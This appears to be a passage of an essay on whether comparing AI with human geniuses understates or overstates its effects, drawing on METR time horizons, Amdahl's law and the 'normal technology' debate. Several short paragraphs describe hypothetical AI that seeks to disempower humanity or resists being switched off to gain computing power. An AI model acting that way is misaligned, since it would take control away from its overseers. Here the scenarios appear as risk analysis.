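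Estimates of how fast horizons grow are more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR averages only successful attempts, so if five people try a task and only the two fastest finish, the task looks shorter than it is for most people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for such problems. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 10 hours could be about 4 hours or 23. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might affect the doubling time.

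Both figures apply only to tidy tasks. For 1 September 2026, Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores, compared with about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. Part of this gap may have nothing to do with AI, since some of the employees' requests may be impossible for a person too, but nobody timed a person on them.

### When human baselines run out

Testers can measure a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, only if they have tasks that it fails. By early 2026 METR was running short of them. Its original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). That month it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the range was so wide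 because METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. For many of the longest tasks, METR also had only an estimate of how long people would take.

New tasks are expensive because somebody has to do them. If METR made 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and had two people attempt each one, it would need:

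50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of this at more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of inventing the tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* includes the objection that longer tests are also less realistic, since most jobs that take more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. They depend on colleagues, customers and earlier decisions.

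Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that the concept of a time horizon may stop being meaningful for very long tasks. Five programmers can divide up a project that would take one person a month, though they can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug. If a year-long project is a collection of week-long tasks, an AI that reliably completed those tasks could complete the whole project, and a horizon of a year would mean little more than a horizon of a week. Cotra doesn't think this would work perfectly, because dividing up a project is hard too. Splitting six months of work into pieces that people could do without understanding the whole might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a large team.

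In METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues found public models with time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who took the same tests. When a model beats everyone in the comparison group, researchers can't use the group's results to measure how far ahead it is.

Human baselines are still useful for work that calls for judgement, where models are weaker. Newsroom America gives a likely reason. Companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and works best when a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction, where years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. Work that a computer can check is also the easiest for testers to score, so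 human comparisons stop being useful first for the abilities that testers can measure best.

### Yudkowsky's longer scale

How much this matters depends on how much room there is above human ability. Yudkowsky argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that there is a great deal. The brains of a "village idiot" and Einstein have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, and differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky therefore places the two close together on his line of intelligence, with a mouse and a chimpanzee not far behind. The distance between the village idiot and Einstein looks like the whole range of intelligence to us because we only deal with other people in everyday life.

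Yudkowsky also argues that Einstein is unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and physics is a recent use for them. Even with trillions of connections in the brain, a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

The essay doesn't say how fast AI will move along the line, but many people draw a conclusion about speed from the picture. Suppose a mouse stands at 0, the village idiot at 98 and Einstein at 100. If AI took 20 years to get from 0 to 98 and kept that pace, it would reach Einstein about five months later. On this view, people could spend years laughing at AI's stupidity and have only a few months in which it seemed roughly human.

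The similarity of human brains is not enough to support that conclusion. Engineers don't build AI by modifying a chimpanzee, so a small difference between two brain designs may not be a small step for them. AI's record is also mixed. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, computers took a little more than 20 years to go from raising hopes that brute force might solve chess to playing so well that no human could help them. In 20 months, AI went from completing METR software tasks that take humans less than an hour to completing ones that take more than a day.

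Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. A test can usually show which of two models is better, but not whether it is slightly or vastly better, and Lewis thinks tests of human ability have the same weakness. If so, Yudkowsky can put Einstein after the village idiot on the line, but he can't say exactly how far apart they are. That completely undermines the five-month calculation, though it doesn't show that people are close to the limit.

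### Is there a single line at all?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is bad at most other mental tasks. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

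The first part of this argument is right, but the conclusion goes too far. If one system scores 9 for reasoning and 3 for memory, and another scores 5 and 6, we can't say which is smarter until we decide how much each ability matters. But a third system that scores 10 for both is smarter than either, however we weigh the two abilities. "Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning if an AI is better than humans at everything, or at nearly everything people care about.

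Kelly doubts that such a system is possible, because engineers always face trade-offs and a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. Those trade-offs are real, but they constrain a brain that runs on about 20 watts more than a data centre, which can hold a thousand specialised programs and call on whichever it needs. The Industrial Revolution also did not need an all-purpose machine. Kelly himself notes that industrial machines as a group outdo people at every physical feat, though no single machine does.

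A more serious problem for the idea that AI will pass through the human range is that AI's abilities are uneven. Since 2023 people have called this mixture of brilliance and incompetence a "jagged frontier". Popular drawings show human ability as a circle and AI as an irregular blob that grows until it covers the circle. The Algorithmic Bridge prefers a drawing by the data scientist Colin Fraser, in which AI is a star whose points grow much faster than the gaps between them fill in. Fraser's final version shows humans as a star too, because evolution made us good at reading faces and bad at probability. Human ability looks like a circle to us only because we use it to define general ability.

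If Fraser is right, AI will be far beyond Einstein at some things while it is still worse than the village idiot at others, so it will never be at the village idiot's level one month and at Einstein's the next. This counts against Yudkowsky's placing of intelligence on a single line, but it doesn't make AI less significant. By the time AI has caught up with humans at its weakest skills and somebody announces that it has reached "human level", it could have been superhuman at most things for years.

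Some people accept that intelligence lies on a single line but think that humans have already reached the important threshold on it. With a pen, paper and enough time, a person can follow any procedure that a computer can. On this view, humans are universal learners. A patient human could eventually understand anything that an AI could, whereas a chimpanzee will never understand algebra. An AI might be faster or have a better memory, but it couldn't surpass humans in the way that humans surpassed chimpanzees.

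It's hard to say where among humans this universality would begin. Plenty of people would not discover quantum physics even with eternal youth and a good library. If universality comes in degrees, some minds could have more of it than we do. If it is all-or-nothing and means only the ability to follow any procedure, an ant's brain might have it too, given unlimited time and memory. Real minds have limited time and memory, so a proof that would take people 10,000 years to find is out of reach for anyone alive, even if they could understand every step.

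Even if people could, in theory, understand everything a superintelligence understands, that might be little comfort, because its advantage in speed or numbers could still be decisive. A medieval lord could have learned how gunpowder works from a patient teacher, but that would not have saved his castle from an attacker who already had cannon.

### A formula with no people in it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without using humans as the standard. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula:

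Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, including a program or a person.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
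- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Almost anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 but then continues with 58, and we would think someone foolish for choosing it. By giving simple environments more weight, Legg and Hutter reward agents that look for simple patterns first.

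Suppose that only two environments exist. In the first, an agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time, and describing the game takes 3 bits. The second is chess, which we can pretend takes 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A chess program earns 0.1 in the button game and 1.0 in chess, while a simple learning program earns 0.8 and 0.2:

chess program: (1/8 × 0.1) + (1/1,024 × 1.0) ≈ 0.013  
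learning program: (1/8 × 0.8) + (1/1,024 × 0.2) ≈ 0.100

The learning program scores more than seven times as high, although it plays terrible chess. Legg and Hutter likewise give Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, a very low universal intelligence. They rank it below a basic program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

This scale makes no reference to humans. Its upper end is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A system far beyond any person would still score below AIXI, so the scale would have room to measure further improvement, which a human baseline might not.

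But nobody can calculate the score. To find K(μ), we would need to know that no shorter program describes the environment, and the only general way to check is to run all the shorter programs. Some will never stop, and no method can always distinguish these from programs that just run for a very long time. If we find a program that describes the environment, we know the complexity is at most its length, but in general we can't be sure that no shorter one exists. There are also infinitely many environments to test.

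Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, made a practical version of the measure by testing agents on a sample of environments, each a random program in a very simple programming language. This works for small learning programs, but it would be a poor test of whether a language model could run a hospital, because almost none of the random environments resemble anything people care about.

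The ranking also depends on the choice of programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess simple to describe. If it swapped the two complexities in the example, chess would get a weight of 1/8, and the chess program would win by about 0.125 to 0.026. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But seven bits are enough to reverse the ranking in this example, and people decide which languages are reasonable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence through decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

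### Chollet's defence of the human reference point

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a useful measure of intelligence has to refer to humans. If we count every possible problem equally, no way of learning beats any other on average, because whatever helps with one problem hurts with another. An ability can therefore be general only across some range of problems. Legg and Hutter choose their range by giving simple environments more weight. Chollet thinks we should choose the problems that humans face, since we understand and care about those.

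Chollet argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that a test has to state which range of problems it covers. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, for instance, but surprisingly bad at finding a long one, though the two problems are mathematically similar.

The other part of Chollet's case is that skill alone doesn't show how well a system learns. A program can excel at a game because its designers built in the answers or because it practised for the equivalent of thousands of years. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system gains new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. A fair comparison requires similar starting knowledge, so Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, uses coloured-grid puzzles that require only ideas young children have, such as objects, counting and simple shapes.

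This is a good argument for testing AI on problems that matter to people, but a weaker one for using human performance as the scale. Measures such as how many lives a new drug saves, or how long a computer takes to run a program, can keep improving long after AI has overtaken every human. Engineers can still use horsepower for engines far stronger than any horse because power is a physical quantity, and 200 horsepower is exactly twice 100. Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks showed that human working time doesn't convert so neatly into difficulty for AI.

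Researchers can also compare AI models with each other. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Claude models to help, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the older model was the baseline, this method still works after AI has beaten unaided humans. It will stop working when the person no longer contributes anything, because the hours they spend will then no longer be a measure of the AI.

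## Whether human comparisons understate the size of the effects

Someone who reads that AI will be "as clever as Einstein" may picture one person who thinks at human speed, sleeps at night and works in one place at a time. That picture could be right about how clever the system is but leave out most of what would make it powerful.

A developer who has trained such a system can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and each copy can work faster than a person and without breaks. Skills also spread much faster, because copying a trained model takes minutes, while each new surgeon needs more than ten years of training. The copies can share knowledge too, though this is harder with current models. A chatbot doesn't permanently learn from its conversations, so the developer has to retrain it or have the copies leave notes for each other.

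Comparing AI with one clever person understates its effects if readers overlook that AI could run as many fast copies that share information, and if those copies could achieve much that cleverness alone could not. There is little evidence on what readers overlook, since Hou and colleagues' experiment on wording did not vary comparisons with human ability.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is a good test case because it contains both a detailed description of a future system and a short phrase that sums it up. Amodei gives the system these properties:

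- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
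- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each about 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.
- The copies can work separately or together, and developers can specialise some of them for particular tasks.

The phrase is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The first four properties would also fit a brilliant employee who works from home, but the last two would not. Suppose that one million copies run at ten times human speed and work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40:

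1,000,000 × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 42 million full-time workers

At 100 times human speed, the equivalent human workforce would be 420 million people, more than the United States and the European Union employ combined. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018.

"Country" conveys some of this. Canada has roughly 41 million people, so readers who imagine a Canada where everyone is a genius with a full-time job will be close to the lower figure. But the phrase doesn't convey how fast each copy works. At ten times human speed, a copy gets through 42 working weeks in a week, and at 100 times it gets through about eight years. Adding people can't always match that speed. If a proof takes a mathematician eight years because each idea builds on the one before, 420 mathematicians won't finish it in a week.

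The figure of 42 million can also overstate the effects. Copies of one model probably share its blind spots, so the millionth copy adds less than a person with a different education would. The speed is also an assumption. METR describes current AI agents as typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, which is below even Amodei's lower figure.

A human comparison can therefore convey a large scale if it includes how many and how fast. "As clever as Einstein" includes neither.

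### Large numbers without genius

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI with only human-like skills would be "a civilization-level problem" if it sought to disempower humanity and its population was about as large as ours. His summary on the blog Cold Takes lists several abilities that would make such AI dangerous, including manipulating people, but the only one he calls crucial is its ability to copy itself quickly.

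The population could be that large because training a model takes vastly more computing than running it. Karnofsky estimated that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for a year. Round numbers give a similar result. If training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 operations per second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 320 million years of running time

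That would keep 320 million copies running for a year. The number depends on the inputs, and if each copy needed 100 times as much computing, it would fall to 3.2 million. The conclusion about danger also assumes that the copies would work against people, rather than serve as a very large workforce.

Some people think "superintelligence" is the wrong word because the advantages AI researchers usually list, such as speed, memory and copying, are just better equipment for ordinary thinking. A crane, similarly, lifts far more than a person but still only lifts. They worry that AI could repeat a familiar failing, such as pursuing a badly chosen goal, on a scale and at a speed that leave people no time to intervene.

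Human comparisons may describe the nature of AI's thinking correctly and still understate its effects. A crane only lifts, which people can also do, but nobody could have built a modern city by hand. If AI's advantage comes mostly from its equipment, a comparison that mentions only cleverness leaves out most of that advantage.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply similar reasoning to science and expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, says the amount of thinking AI models do is growing more than twentyfold each year. If AI did 1% as much research as humans this year and its output grew twentyfold annually, it would do 20% as much next year, four times as much the year after, and 80 times as much the year after that. Its output would roughly match that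 of humans for only a few months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade even if AI doesn't improve itself, developers stop adding computing power, and gains in efficiency slow down. Their condition is that AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers". The forecast depends heavily on this condition, because 80 times as much thinking doesn't produce 80 times as much progress if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

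If they are right, the speed itself would cause problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, about issues such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy. Governments took 23 years after Hiroshima to agree on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If everything happened ten times faster, they would have a little over two years. Someone who pictures superintelligence as a clever colleague has no reason to worry about having so little time.

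### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. In the usual form of Amdahl's law, p is the share of the original time that the faster steps took, and s is how many times faster they become:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI makes 80% of a process 100 times faster, the result is:

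1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 100) = 1 ÷ 0.208 ≈ 4.8

If AI can speed up only the steps that take 80% of a process's time, making it cleverer would hardly help. Even if those steps took no time at all, the whole process would be only five times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before. A larger gain would require AI to speed up more of the process.

| Share that AI makes 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
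|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 91% | 10 |
| 99% | 50 |

To get a century of progress in a decade, AI would have to speed up about 91% of the process. People who disagree slightly about how much of the process would stay slow can therefore expect very different effects. If one person thinks AI can speed up 80% of research and another thinks it can speed up 99%, their estimates of the resulting progress differ tenfold, though both might call the AI "superhuman".

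A drug might take 12 years to develop, with four years in the laboratory, seven in human trials and one in regulatory review. If AI makes the laboratory work 100 times faster, the drug still takes just over eight years, and development is only 1.5 times as fast. If AI also halves the time for trials and review, the total falls to about four years, which is three times as fast. For development to be ten times as fast, all three stages together would have to take about 14 months.

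US regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Companies ran some stages at the same time, governments paid in advance, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had results. A drug meant to prevent dementia over ten years can't go through trials that quickly, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts who will become ill.

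Amdahl's law describes only how long one project takes, but AI could also change how many projects succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs without running any faster. With enough volunteers and hospitals, companies could also test more drugs at once. AI could therefore greatly increase the number of new medicines even if each still took eight years. It would have less effect when scientists need the results from one group of patients before they can design the next drug.

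### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think bottlenecks like these will largely determine how fast AI changes society. They too reject human comparisons, but mainly because they think such comparisons make people expect too much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that viewing AI as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. They argue that this reveals remarkably little about whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards recall more than the skills lawyers use at work.

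In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean that the effects are small. They expect AI to transform society over decades. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its future, and to advise treating it as a tool that people can and should control.

They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits adapt. In slides on the essay, Narayanan uses software as an example, with language models as the method and an AI code editor as the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and society might eventually adapt to software that everyone personalises.

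Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test. A tool from the health-software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, very accurately, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the signs it had been trained on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

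Organisations also take time to change. Electric power hardly affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, and factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours.

Developers have to test some products in the real world as well. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill people. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra separates the time it takes to collect data from people's reluctance to be test subjects. Copies speed up data collection, since a thousand cars gather data faster than one, but they probably make people more reluctant.

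Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important question is how powerful AI is, meaning how much it can change its surroundings, not how intelligent it is. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have better tools and knowledge. People who use AI gain its abilities too, so a fair comparison would be between AI and people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people in only a few areas, such as chess, where speed of calculation decides the result. They expect people in many jobs to increasingly supervise AI.

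This view leads them to different conclusions about safety. They want most defences to be outside the model, such as email filters that stop fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI causes disaster by acting against its users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, and worry more about inequality and concentrated power. They mainly advise governments to make society more resilient instead of restricting who can have powerful AI.

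Employment in radiology supports their argument about jobs. Hinton once predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models and employed 55% more radiologists than when he made the prediction, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025).

### The AI Futures Project's reply

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI agents outperform people at virtually every task within about two years of publication. The group disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly in expecting AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that their estimates of what it can't do no longer apply.

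The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group also thinks that early on, only AI companies, governments and armed forces need to adopt AI for its scenario to happen. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own products.

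The figures show that people can bypass slow institutions, but they don't show how much people rely on the answers they get. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan may catch a mistake, but the patient will still take just as long to recover. The point about who has to adopt AI is harder to answer, especially because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis.

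The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. It concludes that self-driving cars took decades because AI learned inefficiently, and that future systems may need far less data. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. But it does show that learning to drive need not take two decades.

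The group also sees no reason for AI's abilities to stop at the human level. It compares assuming such a limit to learning that the fastest person runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This counts against the prediction, although donating isn't clearly against people's interests, since they may want to give.

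The group also rejects giving "speculative" risks less priority. It notes that in early March 2020, some people dismissed the danger of a Covid pandemic because a global outbreak still depended on unproven assumptions. Even if AI never surpassed the brightest humans, it writes, people would face "Einstein, Mozart, and Machiavelli all rolled into one", working many times faster and available in any quantity. Simpler comparisons with humans leave out these differences in speed and number.

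### What Narayanan and Kapoor answered

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the two sides were mostly talking past each other. They expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and had never expected AI's abilities to stop growing. They think self-improvement would make little difference because AI can't remove outside bottlenecks by redesigning itself. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of keeping it.

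On this view, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't counterevidence, because it shows what AI can do rather than how society changes. But people who hold it can't then treat slow social change so far as strong evidence about much more capable systems, which might find ways around obstacles that stop present ones.

The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligent AI could remove bottlenecks, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. This seems plausible for some bottlenecks but not others. A persuasive argument could shorten a drug application's three-month wait for a committee that rarely meets, but not the five years doctors may have to wait to see whether a cancer returns. Forecasting AI's effects therefore requires estimating how many of the slow steps are human decisions and how many are physical processes.

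Slow adoption also offers less protection against harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital needs staff training, legal advice and a budget before AI can help its patients, but a criminal who wants to shut down its computers needs none of these. Kapoor and Narayanan hope instead that defenders will benefit from AI at least as much as attackers do. If defenders don't, AI could cause damage years before it leads to cures.

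Others accept much of the forecast but dislike the word "normal". In the 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035, but argues that gradual effects don't make a technology normal and that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that before ChatGPT, most people would have thought that AI transforming the world over decades was fast. So "normal" may also understate the change, even though it doesn't compare AI to a human.

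### What the speed-ups of 2025 and 2026 show

According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which covers Anthropic's securities filing, the company's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company was preparing to sell shares at the time.

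Even taken at face value, 26% is far from the 91% in the table. If that work had originally taken 26% of research time and now took none, research would be only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The rise from under 1% in six months is more striking, and if it continued for another year, the speedup would soon exceed 1.35.

In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October finding is better evidence because it came from tracking progress over time rather than from one person's impression.

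Studies of other programmers also show that more code doesn't automatically mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law gives one possible explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and had taken 36% of the time needed for a release, then:

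1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

Under those assumptions, even instant coding would make releases only about 1.6 times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix it. But the study didn't measure that 36%, and programmers may simply have used AI to write more code that nobody needed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at one firm and found that pull requests (proposed changes to code) per developer doubled, with no increase in the share that developers later reversed. The title suggests that human review was the next bottleneck. In an older randomised trial, which METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. They used models from early 2025, so the result is poor evidence about current ones.

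There is less evidence on how well many copies work together. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that teams of agents can work for very long periods with little or no help. But building an operating system is a common student exercise, and the agents may have copied existing work. If they did, the project would be weak evidence of what a million agents could discover.

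Mathematics comes closest to having no bottleneck outside the computer, because a proof needs no patients or factories and a computer can check it. The copies-and-speed calculation could be a fairly good guide in such a field, but in medicine it would greatly overstate the gain.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

Whether "as clever as a genius" makes AI's effects look too small depends mainly on the following assumptions:

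| Assumption | The comparison understates if | The comparison does not understate if |
|---|---|---|
| What readers picture | They imagine one person at human speed | They already imagine many fast copies |
| What AI can replace | It does nearly all the steps of research | It still needs people for judgement or checking |
| What extra copies add | They find different ideas or run separate projects | They repeat each other's ideas and mistakes |
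| What slows the work | People can shorten the slow steps or run many projects at once | Experiments, trials or laws keep their present pace |
| Who can act | A few eager users can cause large effects | Effects require most organisations to change |

The comparison could even overstate AI's effects. If a system passes exams like a genius but can't be trusted with patients, and hospitals keep it away from them, people who hear it called a genius will expect cures that don't arrive. But the assumptions in the middle column don't all have to hold everywhere. If they hold inside AI companies, those companies could build much more capable systems while hospitals and factories hardly change, and people who judge AI by their own workplace would have little warning of this.

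## Giving AI human motives and counting only human interests

How much a powerful AI changes the world depends on both its abilities and how it uses them. People often predict what it will do by imagining what they would do in its place, and they usually judge whether the result would matter by its effect on humans.

### Mistakes in both directions

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate anthropomorphism with old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a beautiful woman. The artists presumably found women attractive and didn't think it odd that a giant insect would too. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same mistake in the prediction that AI will resent its unpaid work and take revenge, since a system can plan well without having whatever makes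 humans vengeful. They reject the revenge argument even though they think AI is likely to kill everyone.

Mechanomorphism, the opposite of anthropomorphism, is the mistake of expecting AI to behave like a stereotypical machine. In 1989 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, because machines lacked intuition and imagination. Seven years later IBM's Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue had no imagination, but by searching enormous numbers of positions it found moves that a person would have needed imagination to find.

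Critics of AI risk research think it gives AI human motives. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects to scenarios which assume that, because humans and other animals evolved to dominate others, any intelligent being will try to do the same. Grba sees no reason why software designed for a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose.

That is a good objection to assuming AI would lust for power, but an AI could seek power as a means to something else. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024), a sceptical look back at Bostrom's work, mentions an imaginary AI whose only goal is to list the digits of pi. Such an AI would not care about power for its own sake, but it would have a reason to take computers and resist being switched off, because it could calculate more digits with more computers and none if it were off. The example doesn't show whether developers will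 ever build anything so single-minded.

People who picture an AI as a person can also overlook the possibility that it will behave as no person would. Human traits tend to come in familiar combinations. If a colleague has been patient and honest for a year, we can guess how they would act in an emergency, because we have known many people like them. A chatbot's good manners are much weaker evidence of how it would run a power station. Its copies might also make the same bizarre choice in a thousand places at once. The philosopher Daniel Dennett expected the public to keep imagining a humanlike agent inside every impressive black box, although he thought these systems were powerful because they lacked much of what a human mind contains.

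### Rao's argument from inner experience

Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, goes further and argues that special fears of AI are as nonsensical as a fear of ghosts. Rao accepts that AI can cause ordinary engineering disasters, such as a software update that makes a whole fleet of cars crash. What he rejects is "hyperanthropomorphism", which takes a poorly understood human trait, such as consciousness or general intelligence, and imagines a "super" version of it in a machine. The argument runs as follows:

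1. Traits like intelligence and intention need an owner with a point of view. There has to be "something it is like" to be that owner, a phrase Rao takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay on bats.
2. A point of view develops through coherent experience of a world. A baby gets this from having a body and gradually learning where it ends and everything else begins.
3. The text and pictures on the internet are a junk heap, not a world. Models trained on them, such as GPT-3, therefore have no point of view.
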